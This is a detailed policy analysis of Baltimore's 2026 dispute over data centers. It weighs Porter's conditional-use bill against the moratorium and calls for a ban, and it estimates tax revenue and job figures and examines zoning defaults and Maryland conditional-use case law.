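Under the draft, the company behind the hypothetical 50 MW data center would need approval from an appointed board, with no vote by the Council or the mayor. Opponents would have fewer chances to stop the project through political pressure, but the company would have to meet every standard even if most of the Council wanted the building. The standards would also cover design, landscaping, screening, lighting and public notice. Standards like these are most useful after a data center opens, when a neighbor who can't sleep needs a specific limit to point to. A Council vote wouldn't help that neighbor much unless the ordinance included similar conditions.

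The draft also defines a data center more broadly than the moratorium does. Cohen's definition refers to "remote" storage, processing and distribution of data, so a university with a large on-campus computing center for its own researchers might argue that the center was not remote. The draft includes data centers that belong to the organization they serve. It also covers anything that counts as a data center under section 11-239 of Maryland's tax code, which exempts data center equipment from sales tax. A company that claimed the exemption would therefore have difficulty arguing to the zoning board that its building was not a data center.

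The rule for accessory data centers looks too strict. Read literally, it would keep hospitals, banks and office buildings outside the EC-2 zones from adding ordinary server rooms. It makes more sense as a response to the Hopkins neighbors' worry that a campus building would slowly fill with servers. A citywide law would need to exempt small server rooms or set a minimum size for the data centers it covers.

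The draft does not appear to have reached the Council. In March, Devereux was asking for its introduction "ASAP," and Ramos had not answered Shen's request for comment. None of the ten bills introduced on April 6 dealt with data centers, and the summary of the April 27 meeting mentions only the health equity measure. No record of the draft's introduction had surfaced by December 5, 2026. The Council could still amend Porter's bill to add the zones and standards from the center's draft, while keeping the Council vote and the health assessment. This would fix the largest known gaps in both proposals' coverage, but the Council could still approve a data center.

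## Why residents want a ban, and what happened at the hearings

Photographs by Alvarez show residents standing in front of City Hall on June 29, 2026, with signs reading "No Data Centers" and "Ban Data Centers Now!" The Council had already passed the moratorium, which had probably been in force for about two weeks, and Porter's bill had been pending for two months.

At an earlier rally, on May 7, CCAN Action Fund, the political arm of a regional climate group, gathered outside City Hall with residents, the religious environmental group Interfaith Power and Light, and Sacred Parks and Waterways. They asked only that the Council pass the moratorium quickly. The Council passed it four days later, and by the end of June protesters were asking for a permanent ban. It isn't clear who organized the June rally or how many people attended both rallies.

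The Council could easily ban large data centers by repealing the moratorium's sunset clause, since the moratorium already prohibits them across the city. But that would also keep the 10 MW threshold and the resulting exemption that lets Johns Hopkins build at Bayview. Taken literally, the protesters' demand for "No Data Centers" would go further and rule out even a hospital's server building. Few of them can have meant that, so a ban would also need a size limit or a list of exceptions.

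### The Planning Commission hearing

The commission took up Porter's bill on Thursday, August 27. The bill had drawn a lot of attention on social media, and dozens of residents came to the meeting, which WMAR described as packed. Speakers disagreed about the bill, but many wanted to limit data centers in Baltimore or keep them out. Someone who wanted this could support the bill because it was stricter than the existing zoning code, or oppose it because it was weaker than a ban.

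Hillary Gonzalez, one of the neighbors who spoke, wanted the planners to have time to finish the city's study. She pointed to how upset people were "at even the mere thought of a data center coming to Baltimore." Her comment is evidence of public feeling, not of how much harm a data center would do, but a planning commission holds hearings partly to learn how the public feels.

Porter answered that the city needed permanent rules and that the federal government might challenge the moratorium. The commissioners didn't share her worry and declined to support the bill, which could mean that they recommended against it or made no recommendation. They did agree with her that the city's study should include a health equity assessment.

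Porter lost on the bill, but its most distinctive idea gained support. This also helped the residents who wanted to wait, because the city could now start examining unequal health effects without passing the bill.

According to Alvarez, many opponents said Porter's bill might be well intentioned, but they wanted a full ban on data centers rather than stricter guidelines.

### The committee hearing and the months since

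Four weeks later, on the morning of September 24, the Council's Land Use and Transportation Committee held its own hearing on the bill. CBS News reported that residents pushed back again and that some wanted a ban. The next day Opilo described the Council as still weighing new regulations, so the committee almost certainly did not vote the bill down. It may have approved the bill, amended it or put off a vote.

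The last available account of the bill is dated September 25. No report of a committee vote, an amendment, a vote by the full Council or a competing bill for a ban had surfaced by December 5, 2026. This suggests that the bill had not become law, because several local news organizations had followed the dispute closely and would probably have covered a final vote. The committee, however, could have voted without attracting coverage. The city's legislative file would settle the question, but no copy has been found.

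A long wait would be normal for a Baltimore zoning bill, and for now a delay helps the opponents. On December 5 the moratorium had roughly 159 to 189 days left, depending on how the city counts the year. Residents opposed the approval process in Porter's bill and asked for a ban instead. If the moratorium expires while the bill is still in committee, they will have neither.

### Whether approval rules treat data centers as inevitable

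Residents told Alvarez they were nervous that the Council saw data centers as "inevitable." One critic compared the bill to a plan to "only allow the right vampires to come into the city," and asked, "What if we just did 'No vampires'?" The objection is that the bill addresses which data centers the city should accept, but not whether it should accept any.

Porter replied that the bill "does not greenlight data centers" and that the industry is "not going to stop." These statements could both be true and still not answer the objection. The industry can keep growing nationally without building in Baltimore, since companies can choose among many sites and local governments can turn them away. Harford County, northeast of the city, has permanently banned data centers (Bansil, 2026, *How 2 political outsiders led the push*).

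The critics also go too far if they mean that the bill assumes every project will be approved, since a city can set rules for handling applications and still reject them all. But Maryland law partly supports their argument. When a zoning code lists a conditional use, the state's courts generally presume that the use suits that zone, and opponents have to show why a particular site is different. Listing data centers as a conditional use would therefore concede part of what the residents dispute.

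The bill's approval process could also attract developers to the city, even if the Council rejected most applications. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would spend $2 million preparing an application and that an approved data center would be worth $50 million to it. If the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of approval, applying is worth $10 million on average, five times the cost. If the city has a ban and the company sees only a one-in-fifty chance of getting it lifted, applying is worth $1 million, half the cost. Strict standards and an expensive assessment would make applying less attractive, so the effect depends on details that the bill's sponsor could still tighten.

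### Trust in the people who would decide

How well Porter's bill protected residents would depend on how the Council and the mayor used it, and some residents have little faith in city officials. Johns Hopkins is a major source of that distrust. The university won approval for its Bayview computing center while the Council was still debating the moratorium, according to *Johns Hopkins gets $9 million for new data center* (Overs and Longo de Freitas, 2026). The building will expand a research computing center that opened there in 2015.

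The petition *Stop The Hopkins Bayview Data Center* says data centers are "being green lit with little to no community input." Its demands are addressed to Governor Moore, Mayor Scott and the entire City Council.

The petition spreads the blame too widely. The state's Board of Public Works, made up of the governor, the comptroller and the treasurer, approved the money for Bayview. The city's Board of Estimates approved the work for the university's other disputed building, the Data Science and AI Institute. The full Council made neither decision. Its main vote on data centers so far was to prohibit large ones for a year.

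Still, the mayor and the Council president both sit on the Board of Estimates. The mayor would also sign or veto any data center ordinance, and the Council president would preside over the vote. Residents who felt ignored over Hopkins have some reason to expect the same treatment.

They also worry about developers' influence. In May, Brittany Baker, the Maryland director of CCAN, warned in testimony on the moratorium that letting projects move forward during the pause would give developers "unwarranted political power to influence the regulatory process," the Miami Herald reported. CCAN still endorsed the version of the moratorium that the committee approved. Baker's warning also applies to Porter's bill, which would have each developer ask the Council for a favorable vote on a specific property. A developer with millions of dollars at stake can pay for lawyers and lobbyists through months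 of hearings, while most residents would have to take time off work to attend.

Porter responds to concerns like these by saying that her process includes public participation and "accountable decision-making." Voters can vote against a member who approves an unpopular project, but the next Council election is in 2028. A member who approved a data center in the summer of 2027 wouldn't face voters for about a year, and construction could be well under way by then.

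Distrust of the Council is a better argument for fixed limits that officials can't waive for a favored project than for a ban, because the Council would have to pass the ban and could later repeal it. The petition suggests another remedy, demanding an end to data center construction "without community input and consensus." Porter's bill would guarantee input, but her description of it includes no requirement for consensus.

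### Waiting for the study and banning data centers now

At the August hearing, critics called the bill premature because the planners' study isn't due until March 2027. This was probably their most effective argument with the commission, which had no objection to waiting. But if the Council needs the study before it can write approval rules, it would seem to need it before adopting the permanent ban that signs at the June rally called for.

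Residents can answer this by arguing that a mistaken ban is easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. If the Council bans data centers and the study then finds that some would do little harm, the Council can change the law, and the city will have lost some time and perhaps an investor. But if the study finds serious harm after the Council has approved a data center, the building will already be there, and its owner will have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. So it makes sense to keep data centers out until the study is finished.

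That reasoning supports a longer moratorium at least as well as a ban. A longer moratorium is also closer to Gonzalez's request in August for time to think. Residents who want a permanent ban now have to argue that they already know enough to justify one, whatever the planners find.

Porter warned that the city might lose the moratorium before the study is finished, which is an argument against waiting but not against a ban.

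Commissioners declined to support this bill and wanted a broader study, but they did not recommend a permanent ban on data centers in Baltimore either.

### Harms that conditions might not fix

Some opponents believe no conditions could make a data center acceptable. Baker made the broadest case against data centers in May, when she said in a CCAN Action Fund statement that they endangered utility customers, water supplies, public health, working people and efforts to cut greenhouse gases. She was arguing for the moratorium, but people who want a ban can make the same objections.

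The Council could reduce the noise and exhaust that reach neighbors by requiring quieter cooling equipment, cleaner generators or a greater distance from homes. It would have more trouble using conditions to address electricity rates and greenhouse gases, because the effects of one building spread across a whole region. A health equity assessment of the surrounding blocks would miss most of those effects.

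But a city ban wouldn't solve the regional problems either. If a company built its data center a few miles away in Baltimore County instead, the facility would draw power from the same regional grid, and BGE delivers electricity there too. City residents would avoid the noise and exhaust but would still face much of the effect on power prices. Concern about electricity bills is therefore mainly a reason for state or regional rules. Cohen seemed to accept this in March, when he said he hoped the city would use the year to work with "our partners in state government to meaningfully regulate the technology," according to ArcaMax.

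Cohen also came closest to replying directly on harm. At the May hearing he spoke of "the negative externalities that are inherent in data centers," meaning harms that fall on people other than the owner, and said the city should make sure they didn't fall on residents, WCBM reported. He thus agreed with the opponents that data centers do harm, but thought the city might be able to shift the burden. This is plausible for financial costs, such as the price of a new substation, which a data center's owner could cover in full. It is less plausible for air pollution, because a payment wouldn't stop a neighbor with asthma from breathing the exhaust.

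Doubting that any conditions could be enough is also different from doubting that Baltimore would enforce them. The neighbors' experience with Hopkins, whose promise about its AI institute was only verbal, mostly supports the second doubt. Porter's bill would improve on that promise because the Council could write conditions into an ordinance. But someone would still have to inspect the generators and measure the noise at night for as long as the building operated. Residents who think the city would do this badly can reasonably prefer a ban, which is much easier to enforce because a large data center is hard to build unnoticed.

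### The organizations behind the campaign

Several organizations fought for the moratorium in the spring, but their statements from that time do not show that all of them support a ban. The statements asked for different things, and none concerned Porter's bill.

The Community Law Center pushed hardest for faster action. Its executive director, Amy Petkovsek, joined Cohen when he announced the moratorium, then told Baltimore Brew (2026), a local news site, that "many more steps" were needed "right now to protect the public." But the center's draft law would still allow some data centers.

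Abre' Conner, the NAACP's environmental director, hoped other cities would follow Baltimore in listening to people "before placing a data center in their neighborhood." Conner's remark leaves open what cities should do after listening.

| Group or campaign | What it asked for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Community Law Center | The moratorium, plus permanent zoning limits at once | March 2026 |
| CCAN Action Fund | The moratorium, to give regulation "time to catch up" | May 2026 |
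| Food & Water Watch | The moratorium, and a study of whether data centers can coexist with residents' needs | May 2026 |
| NAACP | The moratorium, and a hearing for residents before anyone builds | May 2026 |
| Bayview petition | No construction without community input and consensus | After the May 6 funding vote |
| Protesters at City Hall | A ban | June 2026 |

These groups may have hardened their positions after Porter introduced her bill, as the residents at City Hall apparently did. But the alliance that won the moratorium included people who would accept some data centers under strict rules. Porter might still win some of them over by adding firm limits to her bill.

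### What turnout can show about opinion

The hearings show that a group of residents cares a great deal about data centers and can keep turning up, but they are much weaker evidence of what the rest of the city thinks. Dozens of Baltimore's roughly 570,000 residents attended the committee's meeting on the morning of Thursday, August 27, when many people were at work.

The petition reached more people, but its 450 verified signatures equal less than 0.1% of the city's population, and people outside the city can sign it online. The petition also concerns a university project that the moratorium didn't stop, so the signatures don't measure opposition to Porter's bill.

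A crowded hearing can also make opposition look more widespread than it is, because people with strong objections are much more likely to attend. Suppose only 10 percent of residents, or 57,000 people, strongly oppose data centers, and one in 1,000 of them comes to a hearing, compared with one in 50,000 of the other 513,000 residents. The audience would include 57 strong opponents and about 10 other people, so strong opponents would make up about 85 percent of it.

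The hearing might also have looked the same if 60 percent of residents strongly opposed data centers but few of them had heard about it. Low attendance is therefore no evidence that residents are content, especially when the hearing is on a zoning bill whose title means little to most of them.

Council members have good reason to take the opposition seriously, because people who spend a morning testifying are likely to vote and often live near places where a data center might go. But to learn what the whole city thinks, members would need to survey a random sample of residents. A survey of 600 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

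The wording of the questions would matter, because people who want a ban and people who support Porter's bill might both say yes to "stricter rules for data centers." To separate the two groups, a pollster would have to ask whether the Council should be able to approve a large data center that met strict conditions, or whether the city should prohibit all of them.

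## The case for allowing some data centers

Supporters of data centers in Maryland say the buildings would bring in property tax, give construction workers years of employment, put old industrial land back into use and supply computing for research and medicine. They have argued this mainly before the state legislature, though business groups also spoke at the City Council's hearing in May. Most supporters stand to gain from construction, so their figures need checking.

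### The supporters and their interests

The Maryland Tech Council, the state's largest technology and life science trade association, has led the campaign. In 2025 it launched the Data Center Alliance of Maryland, which told the General Assembly that its members include data center builders and operators as well as labor organizations. Kelly Schulz, the Tech Council's chief executive and a former state commerce secretary, told The Banner that local governments facing "revenue crunches" were looking for more commercial development.

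The economist Anirban Basu made the fiscal argument: "Data centers create tax base without creating a lot of demand for public services." Basu heads Sage Policy Group, the consulting firm that wrote the Tech Council's economic studies. *Maryland Data Center Impact* (Mangum, Zorn and Arel, 2020), a study from the technology trade group NetChoice, likewise found that a large data center would pay four Maryland counties far more than it cost them in services. This is plausible because data centers employ few people and so add little demand for services such as schools, but that makes the argument hard to reconcile with the claim that they create a lot of jobs.

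The building trades care most about construction. Chris Madello, who represents the plumbers' and pipefitters' union on data center projects, wrote in *Maryland Already Chose a Data-Driven Path on Data Centers* that a canceled project means "thousands of jobs that never materialize." He wanted legislators to wait for the state's study before adding restrictions. Baltimore residents also want officials to wait for a study, but the city's moratorium keeps large data centers out in the meantime, while the state had no such pause.

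State officials have been less consistent. Stephen Rice, deputy secretary of the Department of Commerce, which recruits businesses, said data centers were how Maryland would "win the decade and own the future." In 2024 Governor Moore signed a law easing the rules on backup generators and predicted it would "supercharge" the industry, but by September 2026 he wanted to repeal the industry's main tax break.

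### Construction work and permanent jobs

According to The Banner, the Tech Council estimates that an 800,000-square-foot data center would support 5,000 jobs during construction and 500 permanent ones. *The Economic Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George's County* (2025), another study the Tech Council published, pairs the same floor area with 300 MW of power. Together, these figures imply about 1.7 permanent jobs per megawatt.

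The 500 jobs probably include some elsewhere in the economy, such as at suppliers and at shops where employees spend their wages. The Tech Council said in a Business Wire announcement that each direct job creates more than two others. If so, fewer than 170 of the 500 jobs would be at the data center itself, or less than 0.6 per megawatt.

| | 300 MW facility | 50 MW facility at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
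| Jobs during construction | 5,000 | About 830 |
| All permanent jobs | 500 | About 83 |
| Direct permanent jobs, if the 500 includes the others | Under 170 | Under 28 |

These jobs would pay well, at nearly $100,000 a year, 55 percent above the state average. But a building that uses as much electricity as 36,500 homes would provide very few of them. Raychel Gadson told the Council in May that a center employing "a small number of people or even almost no people" was not an investment in the city, the Miami Herald reported. The industry's own figures on permanent jobs mostly support her.

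The Data Center Coalition, a national industry group, gave legislators much larger figures for the whole state in 2023: 7,780 direct jobs, 40,560 total jobs and $646 million in state and local taxes. The Banner cites a count of 41 data centers in Maryland, which would mean an average of about 190 direct jobs each. Sage's figures suggest fewer jobs than that at a 300 MW facility, and most of the 41 are much smaller, so the coalition is almost certainly counting people who work outside the data centers.

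Construction work is a stronger argument. Maryland Tech Council's *The Opportunity* says a project often provides five years of work, which is a long time for a pipefitter who needs work. But the "careers that last decades" that Madello describes would require a steady series of projects. One 50 MW building wouldn't be enough, and the prospect of more wouldn't reassure residents who fear that a first approval will lead to others. The estimates also don't show how many of the workers would live in Baltimore.

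### Frederick County

Frederick County has Maryland's only large-scale data center development, according to *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026). It stands on the 2,100-acre site of the former Eastalco aluminum smelter, which makes it the best local example of reusing industrial land. Smelting uses enormous amounts of electricity, so a site like this is likely to have strong power connections already. Old industrial land can also be expensive to clean up for housing.

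Baltimore has old industrial land too, but not 2,100 acres of it in one place. A data center there would probably be much closer to homes, and neighborhoods like Curtis Bay already live with heavy industry. The city would also give up whatever else could go on the land, including businesses that employ more people per acre.

The available revenue figure for Frederick County is a 2023 projection by Sage, which estimated that 16 million square feet of data centers would bring in more than $40 million a year in county taxes, or about $2.50 per square foot. As of December 5, 2026, no published account had surfaced of how much the county has collected so far or how many people work in its data centers. Baltimore officials discussed Frederick as a model in May, when most of the development's returns were still in the future.

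The county's recent experience shows that it is hard to bargain late. On September 1, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced a $110 million agreement with Catellus, the developer of the smelter site. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) lists $30 million for an elementary school, $40 million for a community center and recreation, and $14.5 million for job training. Catellus would also have cut its data centers' floor area by nearly 20 percent and their drinking water use by 80 percent, and set aside 433 acres as a nature reserve.

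Fitzwater rejected the deal thirteen days later, after hearing residents' concerns (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*). She also extended the county's pause on new applications until July 1, 2027. MeriTalk reported that the pause had begun on July 1. Fitzwater had said the agreement "reduces the impact of already approved data center development," so Catellus may still be able to build what the county approved, without those reductions. Baltimore would be in a better position under Porter's bill because the Council could seek terms before it approved anything.

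### What a 50 MW data center might pay Baltimore

A data center would pay the city two main taxes. Real property tax applies to land and buildings, and personal property tax applies to business equipment, here mostly servers. Baltimore has published no estimate for a data center, so the example below uses round numbers:

- The city charges its long-standing rates of $2.248 per $100 of assessed value on real property and $5.62 per $100 on business personal property.
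- The assessor values the land and building, including built-in power and cooling equipment, at $250 million, or $5 million per megawatt.
- The company spends $500 million on servers and network equipment, or $10 million per megawatt, and replaces all of it every five years.
- The assessor counts equipment at 70 percent of its cost in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 10 percent after that, which follows Maryland's usual schedule for computers.
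- The company receives no tax credits or exemptions.

| | Real property tax | Personal property tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $5.6 million | $19.7 million | $25.3 million |
| Year 2 | $5.6 million | $11.2 million | $16.9 million |
| Years 3 to 5, each | $5.6 million | $2.8 million | $8.4 million |
| Five-year average | $5.6 million | $7.9 million | $13.5 million |

The average is about $24 a year for each Baltimore resident. This is a significant sum from a building that would need few city services, and it is the strongest part of the supporters' case.

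Tax exemptions could remove most of this revenue. Since 2020 the state has let local governments reduce or eliminate the assessment on data center equipment. A full exemption would cost Baltimore $7.9 million a year on average, leaving $5.6 million. No record of Baltimore offering one had surfaced by December 5, 2026, but a developer could ask. The power to grant exemptions lets counties underbid one another for data centers, but the Maryland Association of Counties wants to keep it. Conduit Street's *Counties Urge Local Say on Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) describes it as a tool for balancing development against its costs.

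Parts of industrial Baltimore lie in an enterprise zone, where a credit can cut the real property tax on new construction by 80 percent for five years. If the project also qualified for this credit, the owner would pay about $1.1 million a year. The state reimburses half of the credit, so the city would receive another $2.2 million a year.

The least certain assumption is the building's assessed value. At the size ratio in the Prince George's study, a 50 MW data center would have about 133,000 square feet. Sage's Frederick estimate of $2.50 per square foot would yield only $330,000 a year, or about $700,000 at Baltimore's tax rate, which is roughly double Frederick's. That estimate leaves out the tax on business equipment, the larger of the two taxes, because Frederick County does not have one. However, AI chips can cost several times as much per megawatt as ordinary servers, which would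 increase revenue from the equipment tax. The city's Finance Department could narrow this range, and the Council should want that done before it votes on any project.

### What the sales tax exemption costs

Maryland also exempts qualifying data centers from its 6 percent sales tax on equipment. To qualify, a company must invest at least $5 million within three years, or $2 million in some areas, and create five jobs, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. The number of jobs required does not rise with the size of the investment. The jobs must be full-time and pay at least 150 percent of the state minimum wage, according to *Post-Sine Die Updates* by Nature Forward, an environmental group that wants the exemption repealed.

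As of February 2026, Maryland had approved 10 data centers for the exemption and denied three, with one application pending, but neither the Department of Commerce nor the Comptroller had data on how much the exemption cost the state. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that campaigns against business subsidies, found that at least 10 states were each losing more than $100 million a year to similar exemptions.

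For the 50 MW example, the exemption would be worth $30 million on the first $500 million of equipment and the same on each replacement, which averages $6 million a year. The Tech Council expects a data center six times as large to bring the state $14 million a year once it is running. Scaled down to 50 MW, that would be $2.3 million a year. So by the industry's estimate, the state would give up more than twice what it collected.

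Supporters can correctly reply that the state loses nothing on a company that would otherwise have built in Virginia, but it does lose sales tax on companies that would have come anyway. If the exemption attracted 72 out of 100 of these facilities, the state would gain $168 million a year from those 72 and lose $168 million in sales tax on the other 28. Leaving aside one-time taxes from construction, the exemption therefore pays for itself only if it changes the decision in at least 72 percent of cases. It might, since data centers have a choice of sites, but Maryland has no evaluation showing that it does.

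Baltimore would fare better financially than the state, because the city would collect the property tax while taxpayers across Maryland would share the cost of the sales tax exemption. Greg LeRoy, who heads Good Jobs First, called such an arrangement "kind of a shell game within the state."

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 560* (2026) would have repealed the sales tax exemption and the local power to exempt equipment. The Pipe Trades told the Assembly that an abrupt repeal would discourage projects already under review, and the Department of Commerce noted in its letter of concern that the bill made no allowance for existing projects. The bill died in committee, according to the Data Center Alliance of Maryland's *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026).

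Then, on September 23, Moore announced that he would work with legislators to repeal the sales tax exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). *Moore wanted to 'supercharge' Maryland data centers. Now he's changing course* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) describes him as weighing an industry with labor support against environmentalists and community groups. Repeal would need a new law, so the exemption was still in place in early December.

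The state's impact report, due on September 1, should have settled some of this, because the Maryland General Assembly had asked for it to cover state and local revenue, spending and jobs. No findings on those subjects had become public by December 5.

### The Johns Hopkins expansion at Bayview

The argument from research and medicine is based on a different kind of project, the Johns Hopkins expansion at Bayview in East Baltimore. The state's $9.04 million covers less than 5 percent of the $192 million cost. Hopkins says the new center will serve biomedical research, public health, engineering, physics and astronomy. It will also serve the Data Science and AI Institute. The university's promise that the institute won't become a data center is easier to believe because much of the institute's computing will happen at Bayview.

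Supporters see a research data center as a shared scientific instrument, because researchers who analyze genomes or telescope images need large computers. This argument is weaker for commercial data centers. A Baltimore hospital can keep its records on servers in another state, so residents would get most of the benefits of cloud computing wherever the data center was built.

Critics see public officials as accommodating a powerful institution. The state board approved the grant without discussion, The Banner reported. When the university sought city permission for work at the AI institute in December 2025, one of Baltimore's top real estate lobbyists represented it, according to Baltimore Brew's *Community takes its case against Johns Hopkins DSAI project to City Hall* (2025). The petition *Stop The Hopkins Bayview Data Center* objects to "developers paying little to no taxes while consumer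 costs soar." The Taxpayers Protection Alliance defends the data center industry, but its *Data Centers in Maryland* also describes the moratorium as "notably excluding" the university's taxpayer-funded project.

The critics are largely right about taxes. Nonprofit universities generally pay no property tax on buildings they use for education and research, so the main fiscal argument for data centers doesn't apply to Bayview. Hopkins and 13 other Baltimore institutions make payments to the city instead. Bloomberg Government's *Johns Hopkins and Other Nonprofits Double Payments to Baltimore* (2025) put the total at $6 million for 2025, rising to $12 million in 2030. The hypothetical commercial data center, with no exemptions, would pay more on average than all 14 institutions combined.

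The claim of a special exception is weaker. The moratorium's 10 MW threshold applies to everyone, so a company could also build a 9 MW data center. But Hopkins is the only organization known to be using the threshold, and its spokesman, Doug Donovan, could not give The Banner an exact figure for the building's power. At the density in the Prince George's study, 25,000 square feet of data center would draw about 9.4 MW, just below the limit. The actual figure could be much lower if part of the building is offices. Hopkins could answer the question by publishing that figure.

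## Would the city be protected without the bill?

Porter's claim that Baltimore is "fully unprotected" without her bill depends largely on how city officials would read the zoning code once the moratorium ends. The code prohibits any use it doesn't list, so a data center might be illegal even without a new law. But an official could decide that a data center fits a broader category the code already allows, and a company might then build one without a Council vote. No written advice on this question from the city's Law or Planning departments had surfaced by December 5, 2026.

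### What the code does with unlisted uses

Baltimore's zoning code has tables showing which uses each district allows, and its *General Provisions* explain the symbols. "P" means an owner can have the use without special approval, "CB" means the zoning board must approve it, and "CO" means the Council must approve it by ordinance. If a use has a blank space or isn't in the table, the district doesn't allow it. Porter's bill would presumably add data centers to the tables with a "CO" in some districts.

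The code also lists uses prohibited everywhere in the city, including incinerators, crude oil terminals and nuclear power plants. Data centers were not on that list before the moratorium, but under the code, a use is not permitted just because it is missing from the list.

The code probably didn't name data centers anywhere else either. The Baltimore City Department of Legislative Reference's *Article 32 Zoning* (2024) lists special standards for about forty uses, including banquet halls and farmers' markets, but none for data centers. The moratorium and the Community Law Center's draft each defined data centers, which probably would have been unnecessary if the code already did.

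If these were the only rules, the bill's opponents would be right, because an application filed after the moratorium would fail and the company would have to ask the Council to change the law.

### How a data center could still qualify

The code makes an exception for "generic uses," broad categories that each cover many specific uses. A use missing from the table is still legal if it falls within a generic use that the table allows. A company could argue that a data center is a kind of light industry or a telecommunications facility. Neither category fits perfectly, since a data center makes no goods and does much more than relay messages. But if an official accepted one of these arguments in a district where that category has a "P," the company would not need a hearing or a vote.

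The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for communities that want to limit data centers, warns that if a zoning code doesn't treat data centers as a separate use, they may fit under existing rules that require no special permit.

Something similar happened in Harford County. *Bill No. 26-011 Has Passed. Now Defend It* (Paquette, 2026), a resident's brief on the county's data center ban, describes a 2022 decision in which a county hearing examiner approved the expansion of a Verizon telecommunications site and called it a "communications station/data center." The site is small, at roughly 2 MW, but the approval shows how a data center can grow under another name. The brief nevertheless says there was "no legal opening to exploit" before the ban because the code didn't specifically permit data centers.

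Baltimore's Zoning Administrator, an official within the Department of Planning, would probably decide first. The losing side could appeal to the Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals. The Baltimore City Zoning Code's *Outline of Code Administration* also lets the board "authorize uses not otherwise listed in this Code," subject to section 1-217. This power is probably narrow, because section 1-217 is almost certainly the rule against unlisted uses. In the 2024 edition, that rule came immediately before the citywide list of prohibited uses, which the Baltimore City Code's *Prohibited uses* now places at section 1-218. If section 1-217 is that rule, the board could approve a data center only by finding that it belonged to a generic use.

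A developer would also argue that the Council would not have needed a one-year moratorium if the code already prohibited data centers. CBS News reported in May that they "aren't banned," and Cohen and the Community Law Center both acted as though someone could apply. The city could reply that lawmakers often pass a law to remove doubt. Both arguments are reasonable, so it would be risky to rely on the default.

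Under the Baltimore City Zoning Code's *Applications and Authorizations*, any Council member can apply for a zoning interpretation, so the Council doesn't have to wait for a developer to test the question. Porter or Cohen could ask now whether a 50 MW data center falls within any generic use. A court might later disagree with the answer, but members would know how the city interprets the current code before they vote to change it.

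### Whether the bill tightens the rules or loosens them

The effect of Porter's bill depends on how the city would treat data centers without it. If the city would prohibit them as an unlisted use, residents are right that the bill would create a way to get one approved. If the city would treat them as ordinary light industry, Porter is right that the bill would restrict them, because it would replace automatic permission with a public hearing and a Council vote.

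The bill would settle the uncertainty in any district whose table listed data centers, because under the code a listed use can't also count as part of a generic use in the same table. But this would help only with facilities the bill covers. If the bill applies only to data centers of 10 MW or more, a company could still argue that its 9 MW building was light industry.

A ban would also settle the matter, as would a short amendment excluding data centers from the definitions of the generic uses. The amendment would leave data centers unlisted and prohibited without creating an approval process.

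A short gap between the moratorium and a new law would do less damage than Porter suggests. In Maryland, a developer generally gains a protected right to finish a project only after getting a valid permit and starting substantial, visible construction. A company that applied the day after the moratorium ended could still lose its project to a law the Council passed a month later, because it could hardly design a large data center, get a permit and start building in that time. The risk would grow if the Council let the gap last a year.

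### The presumption in favor of conditional uses

Residents who fear that conditional use would favor developers have some support in Maryland case law. Writing for a state appeals court in *Lev Futoryan v. Mayor and City Council of Baltimore*, Moylan (2003) explained that the rest of the state calls Baltimore's conditional use a "special exception." Precedents from elsewhere in Maryland therefore apply to the city.

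*People's Counsel for Baltimore Cty. v. Loyola College* (Harrell, 2008) says that conditional uses have "presumptive compatibility" with their zone, because lawmakers who list a use as conditional have already decided that it generally belongs there despite its usual drawbacks. They leave open only whether it belongs on a particular site.

The main test comes from *Schultz v. Pritts*, a 1981 case about a couple who wanted to open a funeral home on residential land in Carroll County. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, an official may refuse a conditional use if it would cause harm at that location "above and beyond" the harm inherently associated with the use. Neighbors couldn't defeat a funeral home just by pointing to the processions and parked cars that every funeral home brings, but they might succeed if its driveway opened onto a blind curve.

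In *People's Counsel for Baltimore County, et al. v. Loyola College in Maryland* (2008), opponents of a retreat center that Loyola College wanted to build in rural Baltimore County argued that the college had to compare its site with others in the same type of zone. The Court of Appeals of Maryland held that neither the applicant nor the zoning body has to make such a comparison. A data center company would therefore not have to show that its site was the least harmful one in Baltimore.

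The company also wouldn't have to prove that the city would benefit. In a later case about a Wawa, reproduced by FindLaw, the state's highest court repeated the rule from *Schultz* that an applicant doesn't have to show a benefit to the community. The complaint that data centers employ few people would therefore be a weak legal reason to refuse one, though it may be a good reason not to want one.

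### Which harms would count

Under this test, the Council would have trouble refusing a data center for using a lot of power, raising regional electricity prices or adding to greenhouse gas emissions, because a large data center does these things almost anywhere. Ordinary generator testing and cooling noise would also be weak grounds for refusal, unless something about the site made them worse, such as bedrooms unusually close to the cooling equipment.

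Porter's health equity assessment could be more useful here than either side has recognized. The same exhaust does more harm where more people have asthma, and the assessment would document how many people near a particular site have it. Maryland courts look for this kind of site-specific evidence. A developer could answer that asthma is often more common near industrial land, and that the Council knew this when it allowed data centers there. The assessment would still give the Council a much better case than a general statement that exhaust is unhealthy.

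The city can still refuse a conditional use despite the presumption in its favor. Under a state definition quoted in an unreported Maryland court opinion, a special exception must rest on a finding that the use "is compatible with the existing neighborhood." Baltimore's standards require the city to find that a conditional use would not endanger public health, safety or welfare. Courts tend to defer to the local decision when the evidence could reasonably support either side. If the Council had careful noise measurements and health data, it could refuse a project and expect to win an appeal. It would struggle to defend a refusal based only on petitions and public opposition.

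### What changes when the Council decides

Most of these cases involved appointed boards, while under Porter's bill the Council would decide by passing an ordinance. The rule would probably still apply, because Maryland courts look at what a council is doing as well as what it calls the result. They give a council wide freedom when it sets general policy for the city, but when it weighs evidence about one property, they may treat its decision as "quasi-judicial," meaning that members are acting somewhat like judges. In 2006 the state's highest court took that view of a Baltimore ordinance about a single planned development and allowed a court challenge to go ahead.

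A data center ordinance would look much the same. The Council would need to hold a hearing, base its decision on the evidence and explain how the project met or failed the code's standards. If a member had promised to vote against every data center, a rejected company could argue that the hearing was unfair. Montgomery Planning (2026) says Montgomery County chose conditional use partly because it wanted quasi-judicial review, but unelected hearing officials conduct that review there.

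This complicates Porter's promise of "accountable decision-making," because a member can't lawfully reject a data center just because voters would be angry.

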